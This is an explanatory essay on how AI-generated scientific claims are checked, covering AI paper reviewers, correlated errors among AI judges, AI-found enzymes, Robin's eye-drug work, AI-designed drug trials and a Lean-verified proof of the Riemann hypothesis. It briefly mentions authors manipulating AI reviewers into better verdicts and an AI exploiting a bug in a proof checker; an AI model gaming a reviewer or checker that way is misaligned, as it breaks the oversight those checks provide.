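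Tools helped when they gave the model information or abilities it lacked. Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading alone, and 91% when it could run calculations. Skepthical, the team's own reviewer, downloads the cited papers and compares them with what the author wrote. It found 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training already covered the literature.

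Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers into giving better verdicts, and none of these tests covered that.

### Old errors and false accusations

The same methods can be used to check published work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to count errors in published AI papers and argued that later research often builds on them. Software that collects measurements from the literature also picks up some values that were wrong in the original publication. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes checking the collected measurements against the laws of physics, other papers and an AI model's predictions. Without such checks, the materials an AI suggests as best are often just those with the largest errors in their data. Drug developers face a similar problem when they choose the top scorer from a large pool of compounds.

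An AI search for errors in old papers can also produce a very large number of alleged errors. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three openly available models the full text of articles from eight journals. All three flagged most of the articles as containing "clear errors", and one flagged almost every article. A brief manual check found that some of these claims were wrong, some were correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and some were plausible. The models were much weaker than the best ones available in 2026, but the result shows why a count of errors reported by AI means little until someone has checked a sample.

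### Why a second AI opinion may add little

One remedy is to have one AI system criticise another's claims before anyone accepts them. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a 2026 benchmark, tested this with five models on biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of whether an idea was new. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious and often answered "uncertain". In many conditions, the share of approved claims that were false could not be calculated. GPT-5.4 approved nearly everything, and 75% of the claims it approved were false. When a checker approves nearly every claim, the share of false claims among those it approves is close to the share it started with, so its approval adds almost no information.

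Withholding judgement is reasonable if a person then examines the claim, but it doesn't save that person any work. When models repeatedly refined their own answers, the share of approved claims that were false rose for every model in the study.

Using several models as a jury works only as far as their mistakes are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a jury is worth is roughly

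*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the answer is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake.

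Better models still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so their three votes were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. In the same study, judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from one company. Adding weaker models made the group's errors more independent, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models.

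Neither study involved reviewing scientific papers, where the correlations could be higher or lower. AI systems that check research may often be less independent than these juries, because their agents typically all run on the same model, according to *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. This is another reason to be cautious about the audit by Lee and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers.

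These results are compatible with Litvak's finding that 11 systems together caught 93 errors when the best one alone caught 71. Litvak counted an error as found if any system mentioned it, so even a few differences between models could raise the total. The 11 systems also made about 3,600 comments on ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates, and nobody checked how many were correct. Several AI reviewers are therefore useful for collecting possible faults for people or programs to check. Their joint approval of a paper is much weaker evidence, because they may all have missed the same fault.

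Testing a claim further can help more than getting another opinion on it. *CONFIRM* (2026) describes a system for brain-imaging research that accepts a finding only if it replicates and other measured factors don't explain it. In one comparison, the system accepted 11% of the claims that the scientific literature doesn't support, while an AI model asked for a direct verdict accepted 21%. Each accepted only 41% of the supported claims. Without the replication requirement, the system's acceptance rate for unsupported claims rose by 26 percentage points.

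## What happened when AI-generated biology was tested in laboratories and patients?

Several AI-generated ideas in biology have held up in laboratory tests, but researchers have tested few of them in patients. Drugs designed with AI do unusually well in Phase 1 trials and about as well as other drugs in Phase 2. The strongest result so far is for baricitinib, an arthritis drug that researchers proposed for Covid-19 in 2020 after an AI-assisted search. It later reduced deaths in a trial of more than 8,000 patients.

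### A gene pattern with no known function

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI agents had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the search in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One of the agents' top candidates was a family in which the enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long.

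Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) likens the system to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Many biologists objected. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, which argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. CRISPR's history supports this point. Japanese researchers described its repeats in 1987, but experiments did not show that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007.

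Anthropic did not claim to know what its system does. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), a blog post that compares the company's documents, the team acknowledges in its technical report that it has not shown the enzyme to be active. Yoon and colleagues report that the repeats are highly active during a viral infection of *Staphylococcus* bacteria and appear as separate units during it. These findings are a reason to investigate further, but they don't establish a function.

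The second dispute is about who found the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years but had not yet published. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had also been sharing its research with Claude, and that Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had used those conversations to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system. Bot Mutiny found no public evidence that resolved the question.

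Mestre's account makes the pattern itself more credible, because a second team says it saw the same repeats. If the agents found them independently, the two findings support each other. Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats while reading the DNA directly. This suggests that Claude found them independently, but a transcript can't show everything the model learned in training, and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

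### One statement in five was wrong

Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, produces claims that other scientists can check against data. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research question. It analyses the data and reads papers for up to 12 hours, then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites code Kosmos wrote or a publication.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked outside scientists to check 102 statements from three reports by Kosmos. The scientists did their own analysis or literature search without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

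| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations of what a finding means were the least reliable. There were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

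In one of its published discoveries, Kosmos was looking for a mechanism by which a DNA variant might protect against type 2 diabetes. It searched several databases for evidence that any of 12 regulatory proteins controlled any of five nearby genes. One match was statistically significant (p = 0.042), and it covered only two of the genes. With that many possible matches, one such result could easily occur by chance, but Kosmos included it in a proposed protective pathway. The researchers later found independent evidence linking one of the two genes to diabetes, which supports the gene's involvement but not the regulatory protein's.

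A better-supported Kosmos finding is that a group of genes becomes less active with age in brain cells vulnerable to Alzheimer's disease. Data from another research group also showed a decline, though a smaller one, so this finding has been replicated on new data. Kosmos also generated the hypothesis that the decline marks the cells for destruction. To test that, researchers need to change the genes' activity and observe what happens to the cells.

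Each discovery that Kosmos writes up contains about 25 claims, so at 79% accuracy around five would be wrong. Finding them takes an expert, and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably identify which claims are accurate, new and important.

### The robot chemist and its new materials

Making something in a laboratory is a harder test than reanalysing data, but someone still has to identify what was made. A dispute in materials science shows how this can go wrong. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's A-Lab, robots mix and heat powders, and software identifies the products from their X-ray patterns. In 2023, researchers there reported in *Nature* that the system had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and they presented these compounds as new materials.

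Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their main reasons were that the automated analysis was often poor and that the computer predictions assumed each element has its own fixed places in the crystal. In real materials, elements often share places at random, so many of the "new" compounds were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

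Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, accepted that a person could have done a better analysis but maintained that the lab had made its target compounds. The exchange made it fairly clear that robots can run such experiments, but left much doubt about whether the A-Lab had produced anything new. The software that chose the targets and the software that checked the products both worked with idealised, ordered crystals, so the second was ill-suited to catching the first one's mistake.

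### Robin and the eye drug

Robin, built at the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, has passed a more relevant biological test. It proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. *Nature* published the work in May 2026. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes how Robin's agents and the researchers divided the work.

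Given only the name of the disease, Robin searched the literature and listed ten possible mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. An AI judge ranked the mechanisms. The top-ranked mechanism involved a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows debris from the light-sensing cells. Robin suggested that a drug might slow the disease by making these cells swallow more. It proposed 30 existing drugs, which the judge also ranked.

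People then chose the top five candidates, grew the cells, added the drugs and measured the results. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used fluorescent beads instead because they were available. Experts carefully wrote instructions for Robin's data-analysis agent, which found that a research compound called Y-27632 increased the uptake of beads. After a follow-up experiment on gene activity, Robin proposed more drugs. The team tested ten, and ripasudil did best.

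The size of the effect depended on who analysed the data. In the 2025 version, the agent reported that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a person analysing the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The person had subtracted background light and the agent had not, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe that background as minimal, so it doesn't explain the gap. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an account of the *Nature* paper, gives the agent's figure as 1.89-fold. Uptake rose in both analyses, but the agent's first figure would have led readers to expect a far more powerful drug.

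The experiment also can't show that ripasudil is better than Y-27632, because the concentration of ripasudil was five times as high. The team used the highest dose suggested in the literature for each drug. Ghareeb and colleagues say a proper comparison would need several doses and longer exposure.

*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025; updated by FutureHouse in 2026) reports that the published work adds a test in cells taken from human eyes instead of a long-established cell line. The work also adds a second candidate, KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. These results strengthen the claim that the drugs affect the cells, but nobody has yet shown that the drugs slow the disease in a living eye. Swallowing beads over three hours is a surrogate for clearing real debris over years, which is itself a surrogate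 for preserving sight. Nature Asia notes that the treatments need further preclinical tests and clinical trials.

The idea was only modestly new. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 helped sluggish cells from human donors swallow more, and scientists had already suggested the same class of drugs for the other, "wet" form of the disease. Some people called the idea obvious in retrospect. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, says he took this as a sign that they believed it, and that what mattered was whether it would help patients.

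It is also hard to know how often Robin's ideas would work. When shown the same pair of hypotheses again, the AI judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for human experts. On average, about seven of its top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. But consistency and agreement with experts don't show that the judge can predict which drugs will work. Ghareeb and colleagues also had Robin propose treatments for ten other diseases but didn't report testing them in the laboratory. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) observes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that evidence for the complete loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is often anecdotal. Developers tend to publish the cases that worked, so a success rate can't be calculated from published cases.

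### Proteins that stick to their targets

AI has a clearer record in designing molecules for known targets. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, depending on the setup, compared with a rate of 10–15% that Anthropic describes as typical. An outside company, Adaptyv, tested the proteins in its automated laboratory and, together with Anthropic, released the sequences and results.

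This is better evidence than a few selected discoveries because an outside laboratory ran a physical test and the report counts the failures as well as the successes. The comparison with typical projects is less reliable, since those projects may have had harder targets. The test was also narrow, because a protein can bind its target tightly and still be useless as a drug if blocking that target does nothing for the disease.

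Designing molecules also remains an unsolved problem. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) cites an independent assessment of programs that predict how a drug fits a protein, which found that their accuracy depended strongly on how closely a new case resembled the training data. For the four hard cancer targets that the review examines in detail, conventional laboratory and computational methods were decisive, and generative AI had not yet contributed to an approved or clinically successful drug.

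### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Drugs developed with AI go through the same trial phases as any others, so their results are easier to compare. In the IQVIA analysis that Roland describes, 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies succeeded in Phase 1 over the latest three years, a much higher rate than for comparable programmes without AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2. Too few programmes had completed Phase 3 to compare.

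A 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group had found much the same pattern. By its count, 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 in Phase 2. Santoro (2026), writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, considers 40% an ordinary rate for Phase 2. But it is higher than the 28% in Citeline's data, so the assessment depends on which baseline is used.

If the Phase 1 success rate rose from 47% to 75% and Citeline's rates for the later stages stayed the same, the share of programmes reaching approval would rise from one in fifteen to about one in nine. Roland points out that if AI were merely helping weak drugs get through Phase 1, the Phase 2 success rate should have fallen. It did not, which suggests that at least part of the gain is real.

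The gain may have other explanations. IQVIA matched companies by type and size, but differences in the diseases they worked on could affect the result, because cancer drugs fail more often than most. Success in Phase 1 partly reflects a company's decision to continue, and a company that has raised money on the promise of AI may be reluctant to drop its first drug. Companies may also be quicker to advertise AI's role in a drug that is doing well. IQVIA reduced this last problem by verifying AI's involvement in each programme, but that left it with a small sample.

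### Better molecules or better knowledge of disease?

Santoro argues that AI has improved the search for molecules much more than knowledge of disease. Chemistry and physics, which have firm rules and plenty of data, largely determine whether a molecule is stable, binds its target and is likely to be tolerated. But scientists only partly understand the biology that determines whether blocking the target will help a patient. A well-designed molecule should therefore do better in Phase 1 but only slightly better in Phase 2, where trials usually reveal that a target is wrong.

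The trial results fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence for it. With 4 successes in 10, the true Phase 2 success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. A study would need about 240 programmes with AI and 240 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 28% to 40%. A rise of that size would be large by the standards of drug development, and the samples so far could easily have missed it.

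In most of the programmes that IQVIA counted, AI had designed a molecule for a target that people already knew. One would therefore expect these programmes to have an ordinary success rate in Phase 2, and that rate is little evidence of whether AI can choose good targets. To test that, researchers would need to analyse separately the smaller group of programmes in which AI helped to find the target or choose the disease.

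Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has probably got further than any other drug in the first group. Scientists at Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with software from Schrödinger that combines physical simulation with machine learning. In December 2025, Takeda, which now owns the drug, reported that it had beaten placebo in two Phase 3 trials. Not everyone would call the drug AI-designed, because much of the computation was physical simulation. Its target, a protein called TYK2, was well established, and the FDA had approved another drug against it in 2022. The trial results therefore support the claim that computers can help design good molecules, but don't show whether they can find good targets.

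### When AI helped to choose the disease or the target

A few drugs do test an idea about disease that came at least partly from AI, and their results are mixed.

| Drug | AI's contribution | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|
| Ripasudil, for dry macular degeneration | Linked an existing drug to a new disease | Increased the uptake of beads by human cells |
| REC-994, for a disease of blood vessels in the brain | Linked an existing compound to a new disease | An early sign of benefit did not last |
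| Rentosertib, for lung scarring | Helped to choose the target and design the molecule | Promising Phase 2 trial with 71 patients |
| Baricitinib, for Covid-19 | Linked an existing drug to a new disease | Fewer deaths in a trial with more than 8,000 patients |

REC-994 was the lead drug of Recursion, a company that uses machine learning to analyse images of cells. Some patients' brain lesions seemed to shrink in a small Phase 2 trial, but longer follow-up did not confirm the effect, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

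Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a more complete test because AI helped both find the drug's target and design the drug. Insilico's software picked out the protein TNIK as a target, and its scientists used generative AI to design a molecule that blocks it. The drug is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scarring gradually stiffens the lungs. In a Phase 2 trial in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or placebo for 12 weeks.

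The primary endpoint was safety. Side effects were about as common on the drug as on placebo at the lowest dose and somewhat more common at the other two. The trial drew attention for a secondary result. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 on placebo.

That result is encouraging because this measure normally declines in the disease, but each group had only about 18 patients. The 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of 11 to 186 millilitres on the highest dose, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 on placebo. A rough calculation from these figures gives a difference of about 119 millilitres between the two groups, with an interval that just includes zero. The highest dose also had the best result of the three doses, so its result probably overstates the benefit somewhat.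 A larger, longer trial could show whether the improvement is real and whether it lasts.

Baricitinib has already passed such a trial. Doctors were already using it for rheumatoid arthritis before the pandemic. In February 2020, researchers at the company BenevolentAI searched a large database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases for possible treatments for the new coronavirus. They proposed baricitinib because it might calm inflammation and make it harder for the virus to enter cells. In the British RECOVERY trial, 12% of patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those on usual care alone. The FDA approved it for hospitalised Covid-19 patients in 2022.

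The trial gives strong evidence that the drug works, but weaker evidence about how much the AI contributed. People ran the search and judged its results, and the system was much simpler than a modern research agent. Doctors were already trying other anti-inflammatory drugs, so someone might well have tested baricitinib without the AI. The trial also couldn't show whether the drug affects the virus's entry into cells, because calming inflammation alone could explain the benefit.

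## Which AI-generated claims can be settled without a trial?

A proof checker can settle whether a mathematical argument is correct, even if an AI wrote it and nobody understands it yet. In November 2026, several of these programs accepted a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People still have to confirm that the theorem the computer checked is the one the author claims, and in some of OpenAI's recent papers the two differ. Few other scientific claims can be tested this easily and conclusively, and claims about patients almost never can.

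### How a proof checker works

In Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians, an author writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof as code. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author would call the numbers 2*m* and 2*n*, add them to get 2*m* + 2*n*, and rewrite that as 2(*m* + *n*). A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from a rule of logic, an axiom (a basic assumption) or an earlier theorem. If the author had ended with 2*mn*, the kernel would have rejected the proof, because no rule turns 2*m* + 2*n* into 2*mn*.

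People who write proofs in Lean rarely spell out every step. They use commands that fill in the details, and an AI can write those commands. Neither the commands nor the AI has to be reliable, because Lean's kernel checks whatever they produce. An author can also leave a gap with the command "sorry", which Lean accepts in place of any proof, as *The Math Is Haunted* shows (Abramov, 2025). Lean tracks which theorems depend on "sorry", so an auditor can easily find them.

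The kernel checks each step separately, so it catches a mistake in the ten-millionth line as easily as one in the first. For a long time, the obstacle was the labour of writing the code. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026, Anthropic's AI turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can check their own papers.

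### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, every zero of ζ(*s*) other than the negative even numbers has real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and that almost all of them are wrong.

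On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. He released it only as Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 035*. Reading the code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

The Lean community certified the proof the next day. It applied four tests that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had proposed in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) eight days before the announcement. The last column of the table draws on the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

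| Question | What could go wrong | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | The code proves a different or easier theorem | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library |
| Does the code compile? | Part of the proof is missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and got identical proof files |
| Does it prove that statement? | The code changes a definition or adds an assumption | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate copy of Mathlib's statement |
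| Is the checker sound? | A bug lets a false step through | Several independently written checkers examined the proof |

Only the first question requires human judgement, and here people had answered it in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof. The statement served the same purpose as an endpoint registered before a trial, but a program could confirm that nobody had changed it.

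Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. On a powerful computer, one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a similar set of checks and also found no errors. Both mathematicians used Claude Code to run their checks, so Anthropic's AI helped check a proof it had helped find. This isn't a serious weakness, because the verdicts came from the checkers rather than from Claude, and anyone can download the files and repeat the work.

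The poor record of earlier claims matters little once a proof passes a proof checker. Suppose one in 1,000 claimed proofs of the hypothesis is right. If human referees wrongly accepted 2.5% of the false ones, about 25 false proofs would pass for each correct one. If the checker wrongly accepted one false proof in a million, a proof that passed would be right 99.9% of the time.

The real error rate is unknown, and an AI that makes millions of attempts might find a bug in the checker. Lean's kernel has had such a bug. Using several checkers helps, but they would all share any flaw in Lean's underlying logic, just as several AI reviewers can share a blind spot. To address this, the Lean and Mathlib communities used two checkers that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

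The community's certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves a more general version for a family of related functions, and Sutherland and Rubinstein checked both. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the whole proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six checkers accepted this version. Because it is a rewrite, it adds little evidence that the theorem is true, but it gives mathematicians far less to read.

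A human proof announced the same day was received very differently. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis. The number theorist Brian Conrad had studied it for months and thought it looked good. Torres reports that within hours, readers using AI models had found what they believed were problems. Masullo may be able to fix them, but months of expert reading had not settled whether the proof was correct.

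### When the computer checks a different theorem

A formal statement can easily look right but be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard's post shows a version in Lean that forgets to exclude zero. It compiles, even though 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof can still pass.

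Sometimes the code leaves out a paper's main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proved only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, so a reader would have been wrong to assume that every theorem released with Lean code had been checked in Lean.

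The gap between the stated theorem and the Lean proof is narrower in OpenAI's November preprint on matrix multiplication. The usual way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ multiplications. Faster methods exist, and the preprint's theorem is that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For large tables, doubling *n* would then multiply the work by about 4.8 instead of 8. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, points out that the Lean proof covers only methods that don't use division, although the theorem also includes those that do.

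The theorem has two parts: some method achieves 9/4, and no method does better. If the first part is proved without division, it still holds when division is allowed, because a method that never divides can still be used. The second part might not hold, because a method that uses division could beat 9/4. So the Lean proof can be correct at every step and still not establish the paper's full theorem, just as a sound trial in adults doesn't show that a drug works in children.

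This gap is probably easy to close. In 1973, the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to remove division from such calculations without making them much longer, at least for ordinary number systems such as the real numbers. But readers have to check that argument themselves unless someone adds it to the Lean code.

Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of symmetry. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If the list had left out a group, for instance, the theorem would be false and a proof should be impossible. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry meant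 to clarify what Lean code proves and whether that matches the claim.

### What a correct proof leaves undone

Nobody yet understands the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI, but it relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. The mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman have proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, to simplify the proof, write a version people can read, sort out the related literature and study the proof's new mathematics.

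This work is unlikely to change whether mathematicians accept the theorem. Its value is in finding ideas they can use on other problems. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding can't be separated from usefulness, because people without understanding don't know which questions to ask. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread view that proofs have always been a proxy for understanding, much like a surrogate endpoint. On this view, proofs lose value as a proxy when AI can produce them without understanding.

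Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. That is true, but mathematicians already rely on many theorems they have never checked, and Lean's result is easier to test than a referee's judgment.

Experts can sometimes come to understand an AI-generated result quickly. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Within a month, Dana Moshkovitz had studied it with other specialists and GPT-6 Astra and was giving talks on it, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. But experts can't do this for hundreds of papers at once. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that whoever publishes a result has a duty to explain it,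 and criticises OpenAI for neglecting that duty. Volunteers have started rewriting the company's papers.

### From proofs to patients

The table orders claims by how close they come to having a cheap and conclusive check.

| Claim | Best check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | Proof checker; often minutes or hours | Whether the formal theorem matches the claim |
| A program produces a certain result | Rerunning the code; often minutes to days | Whether it works on other data |
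| A simulation predicts how something behaves | Measuring the real thing | Whether the prediction holds in other conditions |
| A compound has an effect in cells or animals | New experiments in several laboratories; often months | Whether it has the same effect in people |
| A treatment helps patients | Randomised trials; usually years | Rare harms, and effects in other kinds of patients |

The link between formal mathematics and the real world is already a problem in the second row. Amazon uses Lean to check Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, engineers prove security properties of a model of the software, then test whether the real software behaves like the model. The proof is conclusive about the model, but the tests can cover only some of the situations in which the software will be used.

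The least reliable part of a simulation is usually the model. Suppose an AI agent proves that a certain dosing schedule eliminates a tumour in a set of equations. Lean can confirm the proof, and rerunning the agent's code can confirm its simulation, but neither can show that real tumours follow the equations. That requires measuring real tumours, and the results will depend partly on chance and on who measures them.

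The order has exceptions. A laboratory test of whether a designed protein binds its target, like the one Adaptyv ran for Anthropic, gives a fairly clear answer, whereas checking thousands of lines of definitions for a theorem is slow and uncertain.

Hidden failures show why the lessons of drug trials matter more towards the bottom of the table. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems in the summer of 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. A drug company that hid failed trials could pass off a lucky result as a real effect, but a valid proof is valid however many other attempts failed. The missing number therefore matters only for judging how capable the AI is.

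The same goes for the author's motives. Alpöge's employer had a large commercial interest in the proof, but the checkers would have given the same verdict without it. In a drug trial, someone with a commercial interest can influence who enters the trial, how doctors judge improvement and which results are published. Randomisation, blinding and registration are meant to limit that influence, and they are most useful for claims that no program can check.

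## What does staged checking cost, and who pays for delay?

Most estimates of the average cost of an approved drug lie between about $0.9 billion and $2.8 billion, and human trials and review take about ten years. Companies pay for this work, but patients are harmed when a good drug reaches them late or a bad drug reaches them early. Which mistake is worse depends on the disease and, for AI-generated claims, on what people will do with them.

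### Why the cost estimates differ

In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimate, largely from trial contracts, that a company spends an average of $173 million directly on a drug that wins approval. Adding the cost of failed drugs raises this to $516 million, and adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879 million.

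In this model, failures add so much because only about one in eight drugs entering Phase 1 reaches the market. Phase 1 trials cost about $7 million per drug, which comes to about $57 million for each drug approved. The investors' return is a charge for the time between spending the money and approval. At the 11% a year that Sertkaya and colleagues assume, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as about three dollars.

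*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) also includes failures and the cost of capital. The table also lists two older estimates quoted in *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*.

| Estimate | Drugs covered | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Drugs developed for the US market, 2000–2018 | Mean $879 million |
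| Mulcahy and colleagues | 38 drugs approved in 2019 | Median $708 million, mean $1.31 billion |
| Wouters and colleagues | 63 drugs, mostly from small and medium-sized companies | Median $985 million, mean $1.34 billion |
| DiMasi and colleagues | 106 products from 10 large companies | Mean about $2.8 billion |

A few drugs that were very expensive to develop pull the mean well above the median. When Mulcahy and colleagues left out two of their 38 drugs, the mean fell by about a quarter. The highest estimate relies on confidential company data that outsiders can't check, and it covers large companies, which may run more expensive trials. The choice of estimate matters politically because manufacturers use development costs to defend high prices.

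Most of the direct cost comes from testing in patients. In the model by Sertkaya and colleagues, Phase 3 trials cost $89 million per approved drug, compared with $2.6 million for FDA review.

### Fewer drugs per dollar, and a longer wait

The cost per drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, so the number of new drugs per dollar halved about every nine years. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Jack Scannell and colleagues, who named it in 2012, partly blamed regulators for tightening rules after each scandal and rarely loosening them. Scannell and Bosley later argued that less predictive laboratory models may also have contributed.

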